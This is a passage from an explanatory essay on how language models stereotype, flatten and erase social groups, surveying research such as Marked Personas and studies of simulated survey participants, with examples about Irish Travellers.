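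Generics may be less common in casual writing than philosophers assume. Peters and Ojea Quintana ran a classifier over about 1.1 million tweets about people and found no generics in 78% of them, although tweets with generics got more likes and retweets. Earlier studies they cite found generics in about 70 to 90% of scientific articles. A model could easily learn to use generics from sober reference prose, so the worksheet's neutral tone doesn't show that its generalisations are careful.

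### Do generics essentialise?

Leslie and the philosopher Sally Haslanger think that generics encourage essentialising, which means treating a trait as part of what it is to belong to a group. Leslie is mainly concerned with frightening traits, which people generalise from "some" members of a group to "most" or even "all". Haslanger's example is "women are submissive". She says that under male dominance women do defer to men more than the reverse, so the sentence can be true and people can have good reason to believe it. But someone who says it also conveys that women are submissive by nature, when social arrangements produce the deference.

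The worksheet fits Haslanger's argument well. It gives no reason why Travellers "find it hard to fit in", so a reader can easily attribute this to Travellers themselves rather than to publicans who won't serve them.

Beeghly doubts that readers always do this. She draws on interviews, reviewed by the psychologist Susan Gelman, about why boys and girls differ. Seven-year-olds mostly talked about bodies or said that God had made boys and girls that way. By fifteen, explanations based on upbringing were more common, and parents and college students mentioned both but tended to favour upbringing. Beeghly argues that because people disagree so much about causes, nobody should assume that someone who utters a gender stereotype has a particular cause in mind. She adds that psychologists also count people as essentialists if they trace a group's stable traits to upbringing, and that those people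 may be right.

This is a good argument against the claim that generics always carry a false theory of human nature. It is less reassuring about a worksheet for eleven-year-olds, who are between the two ages in the interviews. Children also hear much debate about boys and girls but may hear almost none about Travellers. The interviewers asked children about causes but did not test how reading a generic affects their beliefs. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek as evidence that generics do pass on essentialist beliefs. Beeghly herself thinks the possibility of conveying a false explanation is worrying enough to justify speaking up.

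Avoiding all generics about social groups, as some researchers recommend, would be a loss to those groups, because it would also rule out statements such as "Travellers face discrimination".

### Counting words in generated portraits

Researchers used to look for stereotypes in language models by checking a list of known ones. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, wanted a method that could find stereotypes nobody had listed. They started from the linguistic idea of markedness, which is that people mention some identities and leave others out as the default. American writers, for instance, often mention that someone is Black but seldom that someone is white. The method works like this:

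1. Ask a model for self-portraits with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The researchers used six prompts, and took 15 answers to each for every combination of five ethnicities and three genders. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this produced 2,700 portraits.
2. Choose the default groups for comparison, in this case white people and men.
3. For each word, compare its odds of appearing in one group's portraits with its odds in the default group's. Keep the word only if chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (a z-score above 1.96). A word counts as distinctive of Asian women only if it passes against both the white portraits and the men's.
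4. Read the words that remain and compare them with tropes that scholars have already described.

The words for white people included "blue", "blonde" and "freckles". Those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate", those for Middle Eastern people "headscarf" and "traditional", and those for Black women "strength" and "resilience". A standard sentiment-scoring program rated none of the top words negative, so a filter that looks for insults would have found very little. GPT-4's portraits averaged 0.83 on the program's scale from −1 to +1.

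Cheng and colleagues also compared the generated portraits with ones that Black and white Americans had written for an earlier study. The generated portraits contained a higher share of words from published lists of American stereotypes. But the models used a narrower range of these words than people did, and only pleasant ones, such as "tall" and "athletic".

GPT-3.5 used more words from a list of Black stereotypes when it portrayed white people than when it portrayed Black people. Cheng and colleagues reasonably cite this as grounds for distrusting fixed lists, but their comparison with human writers relies on the same lists.

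The method finds words that recur within a group's portraits and distinguish them from those of other groups, which roughly covers two of the three things Corvi and colleagues look for. It doesn't show whether readers take "petite" as a mark of a real Asian woman, or whether the description is false. The prompts also encouraged some of these word choices by naming an identity and asking for a self-description. Both models are long out of date, so the word lists are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the method.

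### More women, described much as before

Most people who ask for a biography of an engineer don't specify the engineer's gender. In *More of the Same* (NeurIPS 2025), Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore left gender out of their requests. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70b for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, then sorted the results by pronouns and titles such as "Ms".

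On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, even in occupations that men dominate in the United States. Earlier models had written about men more often. Developers have probably intervened, though OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o-mini. According to an earlier version of the paper, the models still wrote about women in some manual jobs, such as plumbing and carpentry, about as rarely as before.

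Mickel and colleagues then examined how the texts described these women. They used a refined version of the Marked Personas method to find the words that distinguished women from men in each occupation. They did the same for a second batch, in which the prompt did name a gender, and compared the two batches with this score:

Δ(S‖F, M) = CH(S, F) − CH(S, M)

S is the set of distinctive words for women, or for men, when the prompt specified no gender. F and M are the sets of distinctive words when the prompt specified a woman and a man, respectively. CH(S, F) is the average distance in meaning from each word in S to the nearest word in F. A negative score means that the words in S are closer to those the model uses when prompted for a woman, and a positive score means that they are closer to those it uses for a man.

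The women scored negative and the men positive in every occupation and model that produced enough texts to test. For engineers, GPT-4o-mini's distinctive words included "empowered" and "young" for women and "startup" and "technical" for men. On average, the resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, and it rose by 100% for both genders among software engineers, cooks and chefs.

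The researchers also sorted the distinctive words into 1,500 clusters of related words. In 1,346 clusters (89.7%), the words were at least 50% more prevalent for one gender. The researchers looked closely at 30 clusters that recurred across occupations in all three models. Words about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration and diversity were associated mostly with women, and words about sport with men. Contrary to the stereotype, the earlier version reports that words about family were more distinctive of men.

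These results make sense given how a language model writes. It produces text from left to right, so once it has written "she", it continues a text about a woman, much as it would if the user had asked for one. The chance of getting a stereotyped biography of a woman is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(woman and stereotyped) = P(woman) × P(stereotyped | woman)

Training that makes "she" more likely increases the number of biographies about women but may not change the share of them that contain stereotyped language. Suppose that share is half. Raising the number of women from 200 to 700 in every 1,000 biographies would then raise the number of stereotyped biographies of women from 100 to 350. Mickel and colleagues warn that adding women without changing the descriptions can spread the stereotypes further.

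*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), a separate study of generated stories, found much the same combination. An earlier version of the paper, *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (2025), reports that at least 80% of the characters were female in 58 of 100 occupations across six models. Yet the ranking of occupations by their share of women still tended to follow people's ideas of which jobs are feminine. The researchers also compared models with and without the later stages of training, and the results supported their guess that those stages had increased the number of women.

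These figures can't be taken as a description of current assistants, because developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that language models are known to generate harmful stereotypes, but the studies it cites date from 2021 to 2024. Better evidence comes from the SAFARI tests, in which models from late 2025 still endorsed some stereotypes about Ghanaians and Kenyans. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) also found that leading reward models still scored stereotypical text about gender and occupation above the alternative. Neither study repeated the biography test, so stereotyping in biographies may well have fallen.

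### Flattering stereotypes

Praise can stereotype a group under all three definitions, though under Blum's it must be misleading enough. Blum thinks a flattering stereotype is less objectionable than a hostile one, other things being equal, but that it often comes with something unflattering. For example, people who believe that Asian students are good at their studies may also believe that they are boring and think only about schoolwork.

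Cheng and colleagues object more strongly to "strength" and "resilience", citing research that links the image of the strong Black woman to psychological distress and poor health. They argue that praising people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal. The research concerns an image with a long history outside AI, so it is not evidence that generated portraits make anyone ill. It still shows why positive sentiment is a poor test of whether a description is harmless.

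Even attempts to contradict a stereotype can convey it. In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was distinctive only of women, and "leader" and "powerful" only of Black people. People normally mention a quality when it is notable, so calling only women independent suggests that independence is unusual in a woman.

The worksheet's phrase "strong family values" has a similar effect. Few Travellers would resent it by itself, but in a four-sentence paragraph it takes up space that could have gone to Traveller politicians, musicians or boxers, and pupils finish the paragraph without reading about any individual Traveller.

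### The defence from accuracy

The psychologist Lee Jussim once told his Jewish parents-in-law that he was studying the accuracy of stereotypes. When they asked for an example, he said that Jews really are richer than other people on average. They accused him of antisemitism, and the argument went on for nearly an hour. Beeghly retells the story because Jussim has a serious case that stereotypes can be accurate.

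Jussim concludes from his review of the research that beliefs about groups are often moderately to highly accurate. He finds this for ethnic groups, genders, occupations and college majors, with political groups as the one apparent exception. He also finds that people attribute many of the differences between groups to upbringing and opportunity, so not everyone explains them by biology alone.

People also cannot do without generalisations. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defends making airline pilots retire at 60, although some older pilots fly as well as younger ones. Suppressing true generalisations can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Blum, who criticises stereotyping, calls comparative figures on income, health and schooling vital measures of how groups are doing.

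A defender could add that a language model should describe the world as it is, and that a company misleads its users if it edits out true patterns. Google apologised after its Gemini model, asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father, produced people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. If female engineers do spend more time on diversity work than male engineers, a biography that mentions it is realistic. The defender would say that people now use "stereotype" to mean a true statement that makes people uncomfortable.

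Much of this is right, and it counts against definitions that require stereotypes to be false. The US Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Nguyen v. INS* illustrates the problem with those definitions. American law made it much harder for unmarried fathers than for unmarried mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad, and the government argued that mothers were more likely to form a bond with the child. Five of the nine justices upheld the law, and Nguyen lost. Justice Kennedy wrote of the government's generalisation, "This is not a stereotype", on the ground that it was true. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype may hold for many people, even most, and still be an unacceptable basis for a law. The generalisation may have been accurate, but it was wrong about Nguyen's American father, with whom he had lived in Texas since he was six.

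The facts about a group also support fewer generalisations than defenders of stereotype accuracy suppose. Blum argues that the "kernel of truth" people often see in a stereotype is usually a different claim from the stereotype itself. Irish-Americans may have entered hospital for alcohol problems more often than other groups, but that does not make most of them drunkards. Jussim told his parents-in-law that Jews are richer *on average*. "Jews are rich" drops the qualification, and a reader may well take it to cover nearly all Jews. A model that has learned an accurate average and states it as a generic is making a much larger claim.

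Some stereotypes, such as that Travellers are "close-knit", are too vague for any survey to check. Jussim also concedes that his research does not show that people explain group differences correctly, and Haslanger's whole complaint was about a wrong explanation. Jussim's evidence is about the beliefs of people, many of whom had presumably met members of the groups they were judging. There is no comparable reason to expect accuracy from a model that has learned about Travellers mainly from settled people's writing.

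Even a true, precise and properly qualified statistic can be misused. In 2004 Blum reported that Hispanic pupils had the highest drop-out rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. He thinks a teacher should not treat a particular Hispanic pupil as a likely drop-out on that basis, but might reasonably watch for early signs of trouble and step in sooner. An AI assistant could use the figure well by suggesting questions for the teacher to ask a Hispanic pupil who has begun to miss school. But if it lowered the pupil's predicted grade in a draft reference because of the figure, it would treat that pupil as the law treated Nguyen's father.

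Beeghly allows that stereotypes can be true, so she needs an explanation other than falsity for what is wrong with them. In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping* she holds that stereotyping is wrongful when it is disrespectful or causes harm. Blum instead faults all stereotyping for distancing people morally from the group and stopping them from seeing its members as individuals or noticing how much those members differ. The failure to see individuals explains the wrong to the pupil with the lowered grade. The worksheet hides how much Travellers differ from one another, though it is not about any individual. Beeghly's view also covers both cases but gives developers no single thing to test for.

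### Quoting a stereotype to reject it

Suppose the teacher asks instead for a paragraph about prejudice, and the assistant writes that settled people have often called Travellers thieves and that the accusation is unfair. The paragraph contains the stereotype, but Corvi and colleagues distinguish the words of a statement from what the statement does, and here the assistant reports an accusation and rejects it. The assistant doesn't treat theft as a mark of a real Traveller, so it isn't stereotyping on their definition. It isn't stereotyping on Beeghly's descriptive view either, because it judges nobody by a generalisation. It also argues against the false belief that Blum is worried about.

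The worksheet could still do some damage. Blum points out that a stereotype can take hold as an association without becoming a belief, as when white people grip their bags without noticing as a Black man walks past. According to the psychologist Patricia Devine, whose work Blum discusses, stereotypes come to mind even in people who reject them. A child in Cork who had never heard the accusation has now read it in the worksheet. Whether that harm outweighs the benefit to a Traveller child who hears the accusation every week, and has now seen a teacher contradict it, probably depends on the class.

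Software that counts words cannot take any of this into account. A program with a list of anti-Roma stereotypes might well flag the chatbot's answer that explained crime in some Roma communities by poverty and exclusion, because the answer had to mention crime. It would not flag "close-knit" or "love of horses". A company that used such a count to improve its assistant could end up with one that readily produces the original worksheet but often fails to produce a lesson on prejudice against Travellers.

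## Making members alike and writing in their voice

Flattening means presenting the members of a group as more alike than they are. A set of descriptions can do this without containing a single stereotype. Flattening is hard to spot in one description, which may fit some member of the group, but it becomes noticeable when someone reads a few hundred together.

### Right on average

Suppose an Irish county council asks 100 local Travellers whether they would rather live in a house or on a halting site, which is a serviced site for caravans. They answer on a scale from 1 (definitely a house) to 5 (definitely a site). To save money, the council next door has a language model answer 100 times as a Traveller. These figures are invented:

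| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The averages are identical, but 60 of the Travellers have a strong preference and none of the simulated ones do. The second council could easily conclude that nobody minds and build whatever is cheapest. The Wasserstein distance, which is 1.2 points here, is one measure of the difference. It is the average number of points by which answers would have to move to turn one row into the other.

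The spread of answers in a whole population has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

"Flattening" here means representing a group's members as less varied than they are. Some researchers also use the word for making different groups too similar to each other, which is a different error and can occur without the first.

### Sameness in short stories

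Psychologists have found that people tend to see low-status groups as more uniform than high-status ones. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for this tendency in ChatGPT and called it homogeneity bias. They asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats that included biographies and horror stories. With 500 texts per prompt, they had 52,000. Another program converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content and style, and they compared every pair written from the same prompt:

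cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more alike than texts about White Americans. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more alike than texts about men, and among White Americans gender made no measurable difference. The two most similar stories about African American men both open with "In a world divided by prejudice" and have heroes who overcome stereotypes.

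That pair suggests part of the explanation. Many of the stories about Black men were probably about race, while the stories about White men had no such shared theme. Lee and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5, a model now obsolete, varied its texts less for some groups than for others. They had no human texts for comparison, so they did not show that it portrayed any group's members as more alike than they are.

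### Members, imitators and models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models with people in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They were worried about simulated participants, which are language models that answer surveys or test products in place of people. A researcher gives the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as.

Wang and colleagues think the way developers train models makes them unreliable at answering as members of a group when identity matters, partly because web text rarely includes its author's identity. A blind woman who posts about immigration seldom mentions her sight, while text containing the words "blind woman" is often by sighted people. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore produce what sighted people imagine a blind person would say, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal. GPT-4 did something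 like this when asked to answer as a blind person about immigration, writing that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border.

They attribute flattening to the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely text and so discourages variety. But the objective alone rewards a model for reproducing the mixture of continuations in its training data. Suppose 60% of texts continue in one way and 40% in another. A model that gives the more common continuation a probability of q earns an average score of 0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q), which is highest when q is 0.6. Preference training, which reduced variety in the experiment by Liu described earlier, is a more likely cause.

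This matters because Wang and colleagues expect newer models trained in the same way to have the same problem, and companies can change their preference training more easily than they can replace the web text they train on. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that models without preference training agreed well with earlier human studies when given long life stories as personas. It also warns that estimates for minority groups tend to be less reliable. Even a model that reproduced the web's mixture perfectly would still reproduce what outsiders write about a group.

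The prompt can also be essentialising. Asking a model to "speak from the perspective of a Black woman" assumes that being a Black woman should make the answer different. Given that persona, GPT-4 produced openings such as "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis", while it wrote "Hey buddy" when given the persona of a White man.

To test this, Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people and chose 16 American identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, and disability. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from people who held it, 100 from people imitating it, and 100 from each of four models: Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People and models answered in their own words. Some questions were about what life in America is like for someone with that identity, or about political issues like gun regulation. Others were about whether a message was toxic, or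 how to phrase something more positively.

The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the imitators'. With four models, there were 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, the same was true in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. The researchers found no such effect in the toxicity and rewording tasks.

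White people also score high, though they are not a marginalised group. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because White Americans seldom mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. In many cases, however, the human members and imitators did not differ significantly, so a model's resemblance to the imitators means little.

The evidence of flattening is stronger. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly all of the four measures. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on a scale. Some of this gap may arise because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, but the measures based on wording also showed less variety in the models' answers. Models writing as non-binary people often produced complaints about others ignoring their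 pronouns, while one human participant explained that they were transmasculine and used both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues also tried some remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** Telling a model that it was "Darnell Pierre" rather than "a Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model. It helped less with White names, and no name reveals that someone is blind.
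- **More randomness.** Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely words more likely. At 1.4, GPT-4 matched people on the variety of its wording only because it had begun to write nonsense, and it still fell short on the other three measures.
- **Other personas.** When the aim is only to collect many different reactions to a product, a model doesn't need a race or gender. Random personas, such as someone with a cat named George, produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. In the fourth, star signs and personality types did well.

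### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2023. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, against real answers to American opinion surveys. They wanted to know whether a model told to be both Black and Republican uses both facts.

In the real data, the effects of two identities roughly add up. If Black respondents are 10 points more likely than average to support a policy and Republicans are 20 points less likely, Black Republicans will be about 10 points less likely. A model makes characteristic errors for each identity, so if it uses both, its answers for the combination should contain both sets of errors. But a single identity explained the errors better than the sum did in 79.1% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. Because noise affects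 this test, Rennard and Xypolopoulos worked out that, with GPT-4o-mini's level of noise, the figure would be 40.3% for a model that combined identities perfectly and 84.3% for one that always dropped an identity.

Across the models with the fullest data, race was kept 9.5 percentage points less often than its real importance warranted, and religion 5 points less often. GPT-4o-mini dropped minority identities such as Black, Hispanic and Jewish but kept "White" too often. GPT-5.5 had a weaker tendency to drop race, while Claude Sonnet 5's tendency was as strong as the older models'. GPT-5.5's errors in predicting answers were also about a third smaller overall than GPT-4o-mini's.

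Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated answers within a group were more spread out than real ones, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. The task probably explains much of the difference. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's main test asked a model to distribute 1,000 imaginary people across the possible answers, which lets it spread them over many answers. When a model answers as one person at a time, the answers more often bunch together. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated copies of individuals varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes.

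Models can also exaggerate the differences between people. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire. The models that followed their personas most closely produced caricatures. Personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than six standard deviations above those assigned a low level, while psychologists call a difference of two "huge". Adding more personas barely helped. The researchers deliberately chose unusual combinations of attributes, so some mismatch with ordinary people was to be expected.

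Models also misjudge some groups more than others. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (ICML 2026), Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 human annotators and five open models rated their impressions of 50 groups defined by combinations of identities. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a human-only baseline of about 0.32. The researchers also tested for equal accuracy, which they defined as a ratio of at least four-fifths between groups. Every model failed this test for disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. The annotators were judging these groups rather than speaking as members, so the study is evidence about whether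 a model can stand in for the public.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that the self-descriptions models wrote for non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied than those for other groups. Models also switched out of English in up to 10.5% of texts for Hispanic personas, but in no more than 0.8% for any other racial group. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026), part of the Penn State research on benevolent bias, compared 1,512 generated personas with the self-descriptions of 126 Americans. Words like "heritage" and "abuela" stood out in the models' Hispanic personas, whereas Hispanic participants mostly used words like "work", "people" and "love". The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the prompts specified a race while the survey only asked people to describe themselves.

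### Speaking as a Traveller

Suppose the teacher in Cork now asks for a page called "A Day in My Life" in the voice of a twelve-year-old Traveller girl. The assistant writes, "My name is Mary, and I love helping Daddy with the horses." Is this worse than the worksheet, which at least described Travellers from outside?

In the best-known essay on the human version of this question, *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever legitimate to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her cases is Anne Cameron, an author who wrote in the first person as a Native woman. In 1988 a group of Native Canadian writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books disempowered Native authors, and she agreed.

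Writing in a group's voice can wrong its members by misreporting them, as when a model gives sighted people's idea of blindness. It can also displace them by taking a place or a hearing that should have been theirs. The complaint against Cameron was about displacement, not about inaccurate descriptions of Native women. Wang and colleagues mention research in which sighted people wore blindfolds to simulate blindness, when the researchers could have worked with blind people.

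A writer may also claim a standing they lack. In 2011 many readers admired a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus*, whose supposed author, Amina Arraf, turned out to be fictional. The Queer Arabs' *Jillian York on Unraveling 'A Gay Girl In Damascus'* recalls that many people had welcomed her as an Arab lesbian voice with an international audience. Readers trusted the blog as testimony from someone who was there, so it would have misled them even if every post had been true to life. *Imposters, Tricksters, and Trustworthiness as an Epistemic Virtue* (2020) argues that such imposture can silence marginalised people, but that trickery can be a justified form of resistance, depending on whether it strengthens oppressive and exclusive networks of trust.

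A clear label prevents the deception. If the teacher tells the class that a computer made Mary up, nobody takes her for a witness. But the label doesn't make Mary more typical of Traveller girls, and it doesn't help a Traveller author whose story the class would otherwise have read.

Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, distinguish speaking *as* a member of a group, which expresses a member's perspective, from speaking *for* the group, which can commit it to something. They hold that someone speaks for a group only if the group has authorised them, they intend to speak for it, and the audience recognises that they are doing so. During consultations on a forest programme in Uganda, organisations divided local people into categories such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers and invited "representatives" whom nobody had appointed. In Nigeria, organisers picked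 villagers they considered typical. Townsend and Lupin argue that this silences communities, because officials believe they have heard from them and stop asking.

The council that simulated its Travellers made the same mistake. It may have chosen the personas because they seemed typical, but being typical doesn't give anyone the authority to speak for a group, and no Traveller had authorised the model to do so.

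### Reasons to use simulated participants

Refusing to speak for others can fail them too. *Das Problem, für andere zu sprechen*, the German edition of Alcoff's essay, describes a theorist who was due to address a political debate. He said that, as a white man, he did not feel qualified to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and lectured on architecture instead. The audience, which included many white women and people from oppressed minorities, was disappointed.

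Simulated participants cost very little, which matters most for small groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos note that a single wave of a major American survey contains only about thirty Black Republicans. Many projects could never afford to recruit a few hundred, so without simulation they may ignore the group. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of effects in an experiment on news headlines, though others exaggerated or distorted their size. Getting the direction right may be enough to decide which of two experiments is worth running.

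Simulation can also spare people distress. A researcher drafting questions about eviction could try twenty versions on a model and show only the best to evicted families. Wang and colleagues accept such uses, especially when a model supplements human participants rather than replacing them.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) discusses methods that treat simulated answers as flawed but possibly informative and combine them with human data. In a simple version, a council corrects the model's average by the error it finds in a small sample of real people:

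estimate = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

If 1,000 simulated answers average 3.6, and 50 real Travellers answer 0.5 lower on average than the model predicted for them, the corrected estimate is 3.1. This works only if the 50 are a fair sample, and it corrects only the average, so the simulated answers still vary less than real ones.

Richer personas also help. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, describe agents based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. On survey questions that the researchers had held back, these agents matched participants' answers 83% as consistently as participants repeated their own. That is impressive, but it required interviewing every participant at length. *Generative artificial intelligence and the marginalization of minoritized knowledges in higher education* (2026) adds that such results assume participants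 from well-documented populations, which do not include Travellers.

### If the simulation were perfect

If a model predicted exactly how every Traveller in the county would answer, including the 30 who definitely want a house and the 30 who definitely want a site, it would neither misreport anyone nor make members seem more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues think there would still be a question of whether to use it in place of people.

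For a lot of research, an accurate simulation would largely remove the problem. A company choosing between two toothpaste flavours doesn't owe Travellers a say, and they would lose little beyond a participant's fee if it simulated them accurately. But Travellers have a claim to take part in the housing decision, which includes being able to bargain, refuse or tell the council that it has asked the wrong question. Predicting that someone would consent isn't the same as getting their consent, just as a flawless opinion poll isn't an election, so Travellers would still be left out of the decision even if a model perfectly predicted their responses.

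In another of Alcoff's cases, Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's 1989 elections, and President Bush declared that the voice of the Panamanian people had spoken and that they wanted Noriega out. Bush may well have been right about what most of them wanted, but that did not authorise him to speak for them about the invasion he went on to plan.

It would also be hard to know that the simulation was perfect. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a persona that never changes cannot capture how a person's response to a new situation differs from what is typical of similar people. A resident who distrusts the authorities may ignore a flood warning from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. Harry and Feng's own design lets the situation change which identity is active, but it did not fully match real people either. The council would have to keep asking actual Travellers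 to check whether the model was still right, which would lose it some of the savings.

The classroom case is harder than the council's. If the teacher drops Mary and asks the one Traveller girl in the class to describe her life, thirty children may take her answer as the Traveller view. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* describes the same predicament for the only Black person in a room. Townsend and Lupin describe an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia who resorted to giving his colleagues a blank face because they kept treating his opinions as the Indigenous perspective. Using a made-up Mary would at least spare the girl from being treated this way, but so would reading a chapter from the memoir of a Traveller who chose to share their life with readers.

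## Erasure: what counts as leaving a group out

The worksheet paragraph on Irish Travellers is fifty words long, so it leaves out nearly everything about them, including Traveller politicians, the pubs that turn Travellers away and what Travellers eat for breakfast. Nobody would complain that it leaves out breakfast, so anyone who accuses a text of erasing a group needs a standard of comparison to explain why some omissions matter and others don't.

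Researchers are often vague about what counts as erasure. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine papers on erasure by language-processing software. One defines erasure as a "lack of adequate representation" of a group's members, which Liu and colleagues find too broad to apply. The papers also rarely describe what a better text would look like.

### A definition in six parts

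On Liu and colleagues' own definition, a text erases something when it makes that thing less prominent than a better text would. Anyone who makes the accusation has to specify six things:

1. **Target:** who or what the text erases. This can be a group, but also a language, a topic, a history or one employee whose contribution is missing from the summary of a meeting.
2. **Object of analysis:** the text, or set of texts, in which the erasure happens.
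3. **Background conditions:** the social or historical patterns that the text ought not to reproduce.
4. **Base knowledge:** the information that a text of this kind should reflect.
5. **Alternative:** a text that reflects the same base knowledge but does less to reproduce the background conditions.
6. **De-emphasis:** the difference between the two texts that makes the target less prominent.

The paper's main example is a program that summarises a news article about a police shooting and writes, "He then died in an officer-involved shooting", rather than "police officers shot and killed him". The target is the officers' part in the death, and the object of analysis is the summary. The background condition is a habit in news reporting, documented by other researchers, of playing down killings by police. The base knowledge is the article, so if the reporter didn't know who fired, the summary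 couldn't be faulted for leaving it out. The grammar de-emphasises the officers' part, since "died" can be used without mentioning a killer and "officer-involved" doesn't specify what the officers did.

In this example the sentence leaves out the officers, but the omission harms the dead man and people like him. A text can also erase something by adding to it. When the British diver Tom Daley announced that he was seeing a man and still fancied girls, most newspapers called him gay, and critics said this erased his bisexuality. A text can also erase something by drawing attention elsewhere. Airbnb once said that hosts had turned travellers away "because of the color of their skin", and the writer Amber Hamilton asked whether the hosts had done so because they were racist.

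The worksheet is most like the Airbnb statement. Suppose a critic's target is discrimination against Travellers, and the background condition is the old official view of their way of life as a problem. The base knowledge is harder to settle than for a news summary, because the assistant had no article to work from. But a teacher would presumably expect it to draw on well-established facts about how Irish schools and pubs have treated Travellers. The critic must then write an alternative to the last sentence, perhaps this one:

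> Today many Travellers live in houses. Irish schools used to teach some Traveller children in separate classes, and some pubs still refuse to serve Travellers.

This version is only a few words longer than "although some still struggle with education and find it hard to fit in with modern life" and the clause before it, so lack of space can't explain the omission. The original makes discrimination less prominent by presenting its results as Travellers' own difficulties, so the omission counts as erasure. Leaving out the breakfasts does not, because adding them would do nothing to counter an injustice.

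The most useful part of the definition is that critics must write the alternative, which stops them from objecting to every omission at once. Liu and colleagues don't require the two texts to be similar in length, but without such a limit the longer one would nearly always be preferred.

The definition's weak point is the background conditions, which can include any pattern that someone considers undesirable. A settled resident who thinks the media are too soft on Travellers could fill in all six parts and conclude that the worksheet erases crime. The definition doesn't show that the resident is wrong, but it does make clear that the dispute is over whether the media really are soft on Travellers and whether that does anyone an injustice.

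### Denying a difference

Corvi and colleagues define erasure more narrowly, as disempowering people through a statement that denies differences that matter within a social hierarchy. Their example is "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing", which makes the range of sexualities look smaller than it is. They also count statements that two groups are basically the same, that a past persecution wasn't so bad, or that a group should get no special treatment.

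The worksheet neither mentions nor denies that Travellers are an ethnic group, so on this definition the omission isn't an erasing act. Liu and colleagues could count it as erasure. The last sentence may still count as erasure under both definitions, because Corvi and colleagues include blaming victims for their circumstances, and "find it hard to fit in" comes close to that.

The definitions differ most when applied to a large set of texts. If an assistant writes a thousand stories about Irish schoolchildren and none of the children is a Traveller, no single story includes a claim that Travellers don't exist. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they deal with particular outputs rather than distributions, so their definition doesn't count this as erasure. Liu and colleagues can analyze all thousand stories together, but then someone has to decide how many Travellers the stories should have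 included.

### Four stories in a thousand

Imagine a group that makes up 2% of a country's population but only 0.3% of its judges. A language model writes 1,000 stories about a judge in that country, and in 4 of them the judge belongs to the group. Whether that is too few depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Expected stories | Actual ÷ expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population (2%) | 20 | 0.2 | Far too few |
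| Share of real judges (0.3%) | 3 | 1.3 | Slightly too many |
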